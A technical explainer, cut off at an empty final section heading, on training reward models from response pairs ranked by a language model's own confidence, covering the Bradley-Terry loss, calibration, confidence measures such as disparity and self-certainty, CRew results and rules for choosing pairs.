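# Training reward models on all response pairs labelled by model confidence

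## What reward models learn from pairs, and why confidence might label them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use this score in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, to try to make its answers more helpful or its reasoning more reliable. Because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, developers train the reward model to tell better responses from worse ones using many examples of each. They then train the language model towards responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the response into a single score.

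The examples are preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). Human annotators have usually supplied the marks. A cheaper method uses the language model's own output probabilities. It samples several responses to a prompt, measures the model's confidence in each answer, and marks the more confident response of a pair as chosen. The main example is Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF), which van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*.

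There are two common ways to train a language model with preference data. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model writes responses, a reward model trained on the pairs scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting the size of each update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

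### From pairs to scores

A pair records which response won, but the reward model has to produce a number for each response separately. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A reward model's scores can be negative, so the strength of a response with score r is defined as exp(r), which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

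P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed marks as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6, and the chosen response ends in 102 while the rejected one ends in 96. The loss for this pair depends on the gap between the two responses' scores as follows (with natural logarithms).

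| r_chosen − r_rejected | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The loss drops quickly while the reward model orders a pair wrongly and flattens once the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Most of the gradient therefore comes from pairs that the reward model orders wrongly or only just gets right. DPO uses a loss of the same shape, but replaces the reward model's score with a multiple of the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the frozen copy.

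The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 3 and 1 produce the same loss as scores of 103 and 101, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B for any constant c. The constant can differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The pairs therefore determine the order of responses to one prompt and the distances between their scores, but not a zero point shared across prompts. If one response scores 5 on its prompt and another scores 2 on a different prompt, that is no evidence that the first is better.

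The loss also doesn't measure the quality of responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising it matches how often one response beats the other in the data, as closely as Bradley-Terry scores allow. A reward model trained on annotators' labels therefore learns to predict the annotators' choices, while one trained on confidence labels learns to predict which response the language model would have been more confident in. Predicting confidence is useful only to the extent that confidence correlates with correctness.

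### Token probabilities and calibration

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two candidates to many thousands. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, the probabilities might be 0.80 for B, 0.12 for C, 0.05 for A and 0.03 for D. The 0.80 is a natural measure of the model's confidence in B.

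Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence to the same question, which spreads the probability of one meaning over many strings. RLSF deals with this by measuring confidence only on the tokens of the final answer.

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with actual accuracy. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences,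 weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins. The first holds 60 answers with average confidence 0.90, of which 45 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the difference is 0.15. The second holds 40 answers with average confidence 0.60, of which 26 are right, so accuracy is 0.65 and the difference is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The formula uses absolute values, so overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the second add up instead of cancelling.

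### The case for confidence labels

The first argument is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled preference example costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker payments in an earlier data collection. Examples written by one language model and judged by another cost between 1 and 2 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower human price of 10 to 70 cents per pair, though its annotation took about nine months. Long responses are also slow to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds (about seven minutes) simply to choose between two responses.

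Labelling pairs by confidence requires no annotator or judge model, only the computation to generate several responses per prompt. Lambert's book lists cost as a main difficulty with preference data, along with the need for responses that come from the model being trained. RLSF meets that need because it generates the responses with that model.

Cheap labels can be good value. In a comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both, up to 1,000 dollars. But the judge was separate from the model that wrote the responses and larger than it, so its labels could carry information that the smaller model lacked. A model's own confidence has no such outside source. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also attributes most of its gains to the couple of percent of its pairs that people had verified.

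The second argument is that a model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is correct. This is true almost by definition in a well-calibrated model, because answers given with confidence 0.9 are right more often than answers given with 0.6. *PiCSAR* (2025) also provides direct evidence, reporting modest positive correlations of 0.29 to 0.35 between an answer's log-probability and its correctness for three Qwen3 models.

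Nakkiran and colleagues tested how well calibrated language models are in more than 650 evaluations, measuring confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed on the most common meaning. Nearly all base models, which have had only the initial training, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They suggest this is because ordinary text prediction penalizes miscalibration. If a model puts 70 percent on answers that are right 60 percent of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement.

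Post-training with reinforcement learning or DPO exerts no such pressure. Among three models of one lineage, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in mathematics even for base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. Human preference data may be part of the cause. Research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the reward models used with PPO often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

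This looks like a problem for RLSF, which starts from post-trained models, has them reason before answering, and then relies on their confidence. Van Niekerk and colleagues accept that post-training damages calibration, and one of their aims is to repair it. We can't tell from ECE alone whether a badly calibrated model can supply the labels for its own repair.

### The hidden condition: order within one prompt

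Perfectly calibrated confidence can still fail to label any pairs, because calibration is averaged over many prompts, while a label depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher confidence. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) show this with a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model gets easy questions right 95 percent of the time and hard questions 5 percent of the time. Whichever answer it gives, its confidence is 0.95 if the question is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but all responses to the same prompt have the same confidence, so confidence cannot rank them.

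A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers correctly. For example, it might give three answers to one question confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94, when answers of these kinds are right 70, 50 and 30 percent of the time. The model is badly overconfident, but ranking by confidence still puts the answer most likely to be right first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls confidence discriminative if correct answers tend to receive higher scores than incorrect ones. Labelling needs confidence that is discriminative among responses to a single prompt.

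Taubenfeld and colleagues checked how far the two properties diverge in nine instruction-tuned models on four reasoning benchmarks. They counted how often a correct response had higher confidence than an incorrect response to the same question.

| Confidence measure | ECE after rescaling | Correct response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its response 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model rates its response from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
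| Average probability of the response's tokens | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for a 0-or-1 rating | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The confidence measure with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was the worst at ordering answers to the same question, so selecting a measure by ECE would have led to the wrong choice for making pairs.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later reported similar results in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, which tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and science questions. In 74.0 percent of comparisons between two questions, a model's average certainty identified the one it answered correctly more often. Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, certainty identified the correct one 61.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Using only the answer tokens, as RLSF does, raised this to 63.3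 percent. As a rough estimate of label quality, this means more than a third of such pairs would be labelled wrongly. RLSF computes confidence by a different formula, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

These figures are also a reason to be careful with pooled statistics such as the *PiCSAR* correlations, which mix samples from all questions. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, about 99 percent of the possible comparisons between a correct and an incorrect response involved two different questions. The success rate was 79.9 percent over all comparisons, but 58.3 percent over comparisons within a question. A correlation across a whole benchmark can therefore come mostly from the model being more confident on easy questions, which does not help to label two responses to the same question.

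The condition can hold for one model and fail for a closely related one. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems and tested whether confidence helped to select among finished responses. They took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of the responses to each problem. Compared with a vote among all responses, this raised average accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. It lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 percent for the version trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, and from 58.5 to 53.5 percent for the version trained on a stronger model's token-by-token corrections. They averaged confidence over the entire response, so answer-only confidence might behave differently. Even so, it is sensible to check the ordering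 on a few hundred questions with known answers before labelling any pairs.

### The procedure in five steps

RLSF is the central case of the method, and its steps apply with small changes to the variants.

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the language model. Van Niekerk and colleagues use K = 10.
2. Score each response by the model's confidence in its final answer. RLSF uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer.
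3. Rank the responses to each prompt by confidence and build preference pairs from the ranking, with the more confident response marked chosen. Ten responses allow up to 45 pairs.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then train the language model against it with PPO. The DPO variant of RLSF goes straight from the pairs to the language model.
5. Test the reward model on pairs whose marks come from people, so that the test does not depend on the confidence signal that made the training labels, and test the trained language model for both accuracy and calibration.

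## Sampling responses and measuring the model's confidence in each

A ranking by confidence is useful only if the responses to a prompt differ. Van Niekerk and colleagues get different responses by using chain-of-thought decoding, which Wang and Zhou (2024) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. Ordinary greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it produces the same response every time. Chain-of-thought decoding instead starts one response from each of the K most likely first tokens and continues each response greedily to its end.

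### One response for each likely first token

Wang and Zhou tested whether base models can reason without being prompted to. One question was how much 16 glasses cost if a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60 percent of that. The greedy response from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was the wrong answer, "$60.00". Several other first tokens also led straight to 60. The response that began with the tenth most likely first token worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, 64. On the measure that RLSF later adopted, the model's confidence was 0.994 in the answer 64 and below 0.06 each time it answered 60.

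Wang and Zhou read the most confident of ten responses to each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found step-by-step reasoning in 88. RLSF builds on this pattern. Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that more confident responses are more likely to contain reasoning, and that responses with reasoning tend to have better answers. This argument is strongest when some responses contain reasoning and others are guesses. RLSF starts from post-trained models, most of whose responses already contain reasoning, so confidence has to separate sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. How well it did so varied widely between the models Zhou and colleagues tested.

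Temperature sampling is the usual way to get varied responses. It draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Wang and Zhou compared the two methods on GSM8K, with ten responses per question.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no reasoning prompt | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote among samples, no reasoning prompt | 12.9% | 40.6% |
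| Most confident chain-of-thought decoding response, no reasoning prompt | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Majority vote among samples, with reasoning prompt | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Most confident chain-of-thought decoding response, with reasoning prompt | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Confidence-weighted vote among chain-of-thought decoding responses, with reasoning prompt | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Without a reasoning prompt, temperature sampling did badly because the base models nearly always began with a direct answer. Once the prompt asked for reasoning, a vote among samples came within two points of the best method on the stronger model. Temperature sampling is therefore a reasonable substitute for chain-of-thought decoding when the model already reasons by default. It can also generate any number of new responses, whereas rerunning chain-of-thought decoding returns the same ten.

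Both methods generate K full responses per prompt, so they need about the same amount of compute. Van Niekerk and colleagues identify this generation as the main extra computation in RLSF, but it is needed only to prepare the training data. The trained model answers with a single response, generated by greedy decoding.

RLSF uses K = 10, which matches Wang and Zhou's default. In Wang and Zhou's tests, base models generally became more accurate as K increased, because correct reasoning often started from a low-ranked first token, but the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gained little. RLSF uses post-trained models, so raising K above 10 would probably add little accuracy, while the computation needed for generation would grow in proportion to K.

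### Finding the answer in the response

RLSF measures confidence on the answer alone, so it first has to find the answer in the response. It adds "So the answer is" to the end of each response and lets the model continue. If the continuation is "64", RLSF searches the original response for "64" and uses the token probabilities there.

The search fails when a response never states its answer in the same form as the continuation. Wang and Zhou dropped such responses on mathematics questions. On other tasks they measured confidence on the continuation instead. For yes-or-no questions they compared the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false", because the model sometimes continued with something like "We don't know" at high confidence. They also filtered out empty responses, responses that ran to the length limit, and responses that ended in a question mark, which sometimes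 just repeated the question. Each dropped response reduces the number of pairs, so losing two of ten responses cuts the pairs from 45 to 28.

A match in the wrong place is harder to notice. One of Wang and Zhou's example responses ends "84/12 = 7. 7 dozen eggs." The second 7 only repeats the result of the division, so a model is likely to be more confident in it than in the first. If the search finds the first 7 in one response and the second in another, comparing the model's confidence in the two responses is unfair. Short answers make wrong matches more likely, since a search for "4" also matches the last digit of 84. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these problems by instructing the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, where a program can find it reliably.

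### Confidence disparity

For an answer of M tokens, let p₁ be the probability of the most likely token at a given position and p₂ the probability of the second most likely. The confidence disparity is the average gap between them:

c = (1/M) × Σ (p₁ − p₂), summed over the M answer tokens

Suppose the answer is 42, and the model writes it as two tokens, "4" and "2". At the first position, the two most likely tokens have probabilities 0.90 and 0.06, a gap of 0.84. At the second, the top two have probabilities 0.70 and 0.25, a gap of 0.45. The disparity is the average gap, (0.84 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.645.

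A simpler measure would be the average probability of the two tokens, which is 0.80 here. Van Niekerk and colleagues prefer the disparity because it also depends on the probability of the second most likely token. A token with probability 0.70 might have one alternative at 0.28, or several at 0.10 each. The disparity is 0.42 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, while the raw probability is the same. The evidence for this preference is weak. Wang and Zhou mention in a footnote that raw probability did slightly worse in their tests, but they give no figures.

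The disparity formula uses the two most likely tokens at each position, whether or not the response contains either of them. This hardly matters with greedy continuation, because the response contains the most likely token everywhere after the first step. With temperature sampling, it can reverse the meaning of the score. If the model puts 0.95 on "2" and 0.03 on "8", and sampling draws the "8", the gap is still 0.92, so the response gets a high score for an unlikely digit. With sampling, it is better to take the probability of the token actually drawn and subtract that of its best alternative, which gives −0.92 here.

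### Other measures of confidence

Several other measures could replace the disparity. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for most of them. In the table below, T is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, p(t) is the probability of the token at position t, and p(v, t) is the probability of vocabulary token v at that position. For every measure, a higher value means more confidence.

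| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean answer probability | (1/M) × Σ p(t), over the answer tokens only |
| Likelihood of the response | p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T) |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) × Σ log p(t) |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) × Σ over t of Σ over v of p(v, t) log p(v, t) |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(T × V)) × Σ over t of Σ over v of log(V × p(v, t)) |
| Agreement | responses with the same final answer / K |

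Each of these measures also rewards something besides correctness. Some of the side effects appeared when He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 base model directly on five rewards: likelihood, mean log-probability, negative token entropy, self-certainty and a majority vote among the answers. Their method differs from training on pairs, but it shows the easiest way for a model to raise each score.

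Likelihood favours short text, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A response of 50 tokens with probability 0.90 each has a likelihood of about 0.005, while one of 200 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a likelihood of about 0.00004, even though the model was more certain at every step. When He and colleagues rewarded likelihood, the model's responses became too brief. This bias would be especially harmful for RLSF, since it would favour direct guesses over worked solutions.

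Averaging the log-probability removes the penalty on length but encourages padding, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model drifted into repetitive text when rewarded for either mean log-probability or negative token entropy. Wang and Zhou also found both versions of likelihood less accurate for choosing responses than disparity in the answer. On their 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44 percent with greedy decoding, 37 percent when they chose the likeliest of ten responses, 51 percent when they chose by average log-probability, and 72 percent when they chose by disparity in the answer.

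Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) adopted it because it was better than the alternatives at telling correct samples from incorrect ones. The many unlikely tokens dominate self-certainty because it weights all tokens equally, whereas entropy weights each token by its probability and so depends mostly on the few likely ones.

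The measures can disagree about a single token. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and their probabilities are either 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 or 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The second set has the higher disparity (0.60 against 0.42), which indicates more confidence. But the first set is more confident by both of the other measures, with lower entropy (0.70 against 0.94) and higher self-certainty (1.32 against 0.43). It isn't clear from theory which ranking is better for labelling, because the chance of sampling a token other than the most likely one is 0.30 in both cases.

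Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that how much the choice of confidence measure matters depends on the model. They averaged each of four measures over whole responses and checked how well it separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question. For three of the five models, self-certainty and the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens did better than entropy and the top token's log-probability, which were close to chance or below it. For a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance. For the fifth, the choice hardly mattered.

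Any average over a whole response also depends on the form of the text. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting have higher certainty than ordinary words, in every model and on every measure, so a response full of equations and list markers can score higher than a plainer one with the same content. The average can also hide a single doubtful step. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that confidence separates correct from incorrect responses more clearly when it is computed from only the least confident tenth of a response's segments. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) also concentrates on low-probability tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability ones are generic, though its rankings changed little when it averaged over the full response instead.

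Measuring only the answer avoids most of these problems. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response and hardly at all in the early ones. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the answer tokens gave the best ordering within a question for four of the five models. But answer-only averages may be biased towards answers that take several tokens, because the later pieces of a word are easier to predict than the first. Zhou and colleagues tried removing these later pieces from whole-response averages, but this did not consistently help.

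Agreement scores each response by the share of responses that reach the same answer, so it needs no token probabilities. If six of ten responses to 17 × 6 end in 102, three in 96 and one in 112, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Agreement gives high scores to common mistakes as well as common correct answers, and in the example of the glasses the most common answer was wrong. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, warn that training on the majority answer can reinforce a wrong consensus.

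The bigger limitation for building pairs is that agreement gives the same score to every response with the same answer. In the example, 18 of the 45 possible pairs are ties, and if all ten responses agree, every pair is a tie. The ties are also an advantage, because agreement never creates an unfounded preference between two responses that reach the same answer, whereas the disparity nearly always does. Wang and Zhou combine the two by adding up the disparities of all responses that share an answer. In one of their examples, four responses ending in 18 total 3.5 and three ending in 14 total 0.24, whereas the vote alone would have been four to three. The combined score makes a wrong majority less likely to win but leaves the ties in place.

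### CRew: confidence as the reward itself

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test of answer confidence as a reward. Their method, Confidence-as-a-Reward (CRew), needs no training and scores a response by the mean probability of its answer tokens. They compared it with three other training-free scores, all computed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of all the tokens in the response, so lower values mean more confidence. In LLM-as-a-judge, the model grades the response on a five-point scale. The generative verifier prompts the model to say whether the solution is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" or "No", which measures confidence in a verdict rather than in an answer.

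One benchmark was MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, with 16 solutions sampled for each. The score was used either to weight a vote among the 16 or to pick the single best one. The other benchmark was RewardMATH, which gives one correct and nine incorrect solutions per problem, written by 14 models. The task is to give the correct solution the top score, and random choice succeeds 10 percent of the time.

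| Score | MATH500, weighted vote | MATH500, best of 16 | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-judge | 78.2% | 64.0% | 13.25% |
| Generative verifier | 78.8% | 67.4% | 16.56% |
| Perplexity | 79.0% | 55.8% | 2.07% |
| CRew | 79.2% | 72.2% | 27.12% |

CRew came first in every column. Du and colleagues attribute the judge's weak results to generous grades and to whole-number scores, which produce many ties. They think perplexity does poorly because it includes many irrelevant tokens. But irrelevant tokens alone should push its RewardMATH result towards 10 percent, not down to 2. The wrong solutions in that set probably tended to be more predictable as text than the correct ones.

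On MATH500, confidence beat the other training-free scores, but it added little as a way to choose one response out of 16. A single response from the model, without any selection, scored 71.2 percent in another of the paper's tests. Agreement among the answers was far more informative. An unweighted majority vote among the same 16 solutions scored 78.2 percent, six points more than picking the most confident one. Weighting the votes by confidence added one point, or five problems. RLSF also uses confidence to compare responses to the same prompt, ranking ten at a time.

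On RewardMATH, CRew scored 32.71 percent with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 40.17 percent with the 32-billion model and 38.51 percent with the 72-billion model. The two larger models beat the best trained reward model, which scored 37.27 percent. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, those that were more accurate in mathematics also tended to do better on RewardMATH (correlation 0.83). But the scoring model did not write these solutions, and its probabilities can reveal another model's errors, whereas in RLSF the model scores its own errors.

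Du and colleagues also tested whether confidence identifies good training examples among correct solutions. They sampled 30 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and trained a Llama 3 base model on either the most or the least confident of the correct ones. The least confident solutions produced the better model, regardless of which of three models was used to measure confidence. Du and colleagues suggest that these solutions are more varied. RLSF always prefers the more confident of two correct responses, and this experiment gives a reason to doubt that the preference is useful.

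### CRew-DPO: confidence together with correctness

CRew-DPO uses the same score to select training pairs. The model samples 30 solutions to each question, and the method checks them against an answer key. It pairs each correct solution with each incorrect one and marks the correct one as chosen. It then keeps the pairs with the largest difference in confidence (ten on MATH, fifteen on GSM8K) and trains the model on them with DPO. Confidence does not affect which response is marked as chosen, so unlike RLSF, the method needs the correct answers.

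The results in the table come from training on MATH problems. The RewardMATH column shows how well the trained model's own answer confidence identifies the correct solution.

| Training | MATH500 | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 27.12% |
| DPO on random correct-incorrect pairs | 73.0% | 29.19% |
| DPO on pairs from the model's own grades, first round | 74.0% | 27.12% |
| CRew-DPO, first round | 75.0% | 36.02% |
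| CRew-DPO, second round | 71.4% | 38.72% |

CRew-DPO and training on random pairs both use the answer key, so comparing them isolates what confidence contributes. Confidence adds two points on MATH500 and almost seven on RewardMATH. The second round made the model better at scoring answers but erased nearly all of its gain in solving problems, so one ability can improve while the other declines. On GSM8K, the advantage over random pairs was much smaller, with CRew-DPO reaching 92.42 percent in its first round against 92.27 for random pairs.

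Du and colleagues used the data from the first round of CRew-DPO to train a separate reward model, a classifier built on the same Qwen model. It scored 6.83 percent on RewardMATH, which is worse than chance, while the answer confidence of the untrained Qwen model scored 27.12 percent. The classifier did not use the Bradley-Terry loss, so the result doesn't carry over directly to RLSF, but it suggests that a trained scorer can lose information that was available in the token probabilities, even when its labels come from an answer key.

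### Open-ended prompts and near-identical responses

All the answer-based measures require an answer that a program can extract from the response. An essay or a piece of advice contains no such answer, and two good essays will not agree the way two correct sums do. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the gap between the top two tokens could be less precise for open-ended answers, Du and colleagues limit CRew mainly to questions with a definite answer, and van Niekerk and colleagues leave creative and technical writing to future work. Entropy and self-certainty can still score an essay, but only as an average over the whole text, which makes the score sensitive to repetition and formatting.

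Near-identical responses are a problem even on questions with clear answers. Responses that start with different tokens can still end up with the same wording or the same guess under greedy continuation. In the glasses example, the responses "60" and "Kylar needs to pay $60 for 16 glasses" both had a confidence of 0.058, and a third response with the same wrong answer had 0.032. A ranking would place either of the first two above the third, although all three make the same mistake. Removing duplicates before ranking takes little work and eliminates the most obvious cases, but responses that word the same answer differently will remain and still get different scores.

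## Choosing which pairs to build from the ranked responses

Once the responses to a prompt are ranked by confidence, there are several ways to choose training pairs. For example, a prompt might have four responses, A, B, C and D, with confidences of 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. In the table, A > B means that A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one.

| Rule | Pairs from A, B, C and D | Pairs from K responses | Pairs when K = 10 |
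|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D | K(K − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Neighbours only | A > B, B > C, C > D | K − 1 | 9 |
| Top and bottom against the rest | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > D, C > D | 2K − 3 | 17 |
| Best against worst | A > D | 1 | 1 |

With four responses, pairing the top and bottom responses with the rest is almost the same as using all pairs, since it omits only B > C. With ten responses, it omits 28 of the 45 pairs, which are all the pairs among the eight middle responses.

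Van Niekerk and colleagues form RLSF's preference pairs from rankings of ten responses, but their paper does not state how many pairs they keep from each ranking or how they treat ties. RLSF could train on anything from one pair per prompt to all 45. Anyone reproducing the method should check its public code, ConfidentLLM, before assuming it uses all pairs.

### How each rule moves the scores

Early in training, a reward model gives all four responses about the same score, so every pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by about the same amount. The net push on a response's score is therefore proportional to the number of pairs it wins minus the number it loses.

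| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Neighbours only | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Top and bottom against the rest | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Under the neighbour rule, B loses to A and beats C, so its score is pushed down and up equally at first. The same happens to C. The three pairs therefore start with the same effect as the single pair A > D. B starts to rise above C only after A has pulled ahead, because the loss on A > B then flattens and pushes B down less.

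Training on all pairs separates B from C from the first step. Pairing only the top and bottom responses against the rest never separates them on this prompt, because both lose to A and both beat D. In practice, one network produces all the scores, so they don't move independently, and the network may learn from other prompts to separate B from C.

### Three rules compared on human rankings

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, compared three of the rules directly, using human rankings. They wanted a reward model for role play, in which a language model speaks as a character such as Harry Potter. For each turn of a conversation, trained annotators ranked five candidate responses by picking the best and the worst first, then ordering the rest.

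About 35,000 annotated conversations produced roughly 140,000 pairs under the neighbour rule, 220,000 when the top and bottom responses were each paired with all the others, and 290,000 when every possible pair was used. Ding and colleagues trained a reward model on each set with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeping the other settings identical.

They plot the accuracy of each rule over the course of training but give no figures. Neighbour pairs did worst, and training on them did not converge reliably. With all pairs, accuracy rose steadily for two passes through the data and slipped a little in the third. With top and bottom against the rest, it rose early and then went up and down, which Ding and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to a limited set of clear contrasts. (Their final model reached 88.32 percent on their role-play benchmark,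 against 70.58 for the best existing reward model. But it also trained on several other datasets, so that figure does not measure the effect of a pairing rule.)

Ding and colleagues blame the failure of neighbour pairs on weak, purely local gradients. The cancellation in the middle of the ranking fits this explanation, but there are at least two others. Neighbours are the hardest responses to tell apart, so these pairs are probably mislabelled most often. The neighbour set was also less than half the size of the all-pairs set, so each pass through it gave the reward model less than half as many updates.

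Noise clearly affected the other two rules. Ding and colleagues removed uncertain cases by majority vote and a second check, then retrained. On the clean data, the model trained on all pairs learned faster and kept its accuracy to the end, while the model trained on pairs of the top and bottom responses against the rest fluctuated around its best level. Several experts then judged only the best and worst response in each uncertain case, because even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five. Adding the cases they could agree on to the clean all-pairs set improved the reward model again. Ding and colleagues report no cleaned version of the neighbour set, so we can't tell how much of its failure came from noise.

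### From human rankings to confidence rankings

Human rankings can show how a pairing rule interacts with the Bradley-Terry loss when the order is mostly right, but not how often confidence labels are right or where the wrong ones are. Human mistakes tend to involve close calls, and a second annotator can catch many of them. But a language model can be wrong with confidence 0.85 and right with confidence 0.10. Measuring its confidence again on the same responses gives the same numbers, so there is no direct counterpart to the majority vote that helped Ding and colleagues.

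Role play also has many degrees of quality, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. If six of ten responses are correct, 24 of the 45 pairs compare a correct response with an incorrect one. The other 21 compare two correct or two incorrect responses, so their labels give no information about correctness.

This makes the neighbour rule even less attractive for confidence labels. Suppose that A and C are correct and B and D are not. The neighbour rule labels A > B and C > D correctly but B > C wrongly. Using all pairs adds A > D, so three of the four pairs with one correct and one incorrect response are labelled correctly. Pairing the top and bottom responses with the rest leaves out B > C, so all three of the remaining pairs of this kind are labelled correctly.

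This weakness applies to any ranking, because changes from correct to incorrect alternate with changes from incorrect to correct going down the list. A neighbour pair gets the right label when the correct response is ranked higher and the wrong label when it is ranked lower, so the right labels can outnumber the wrong ones by at most one, however long the ranking is. If the correct responses are in places 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten, there are 24 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Using all pairs labels 17 of these 24 correctly (71 percent), while the neighbour rule uses only 7 of them and labels 4 correctly (57 percent).

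### What a larger candidate set does

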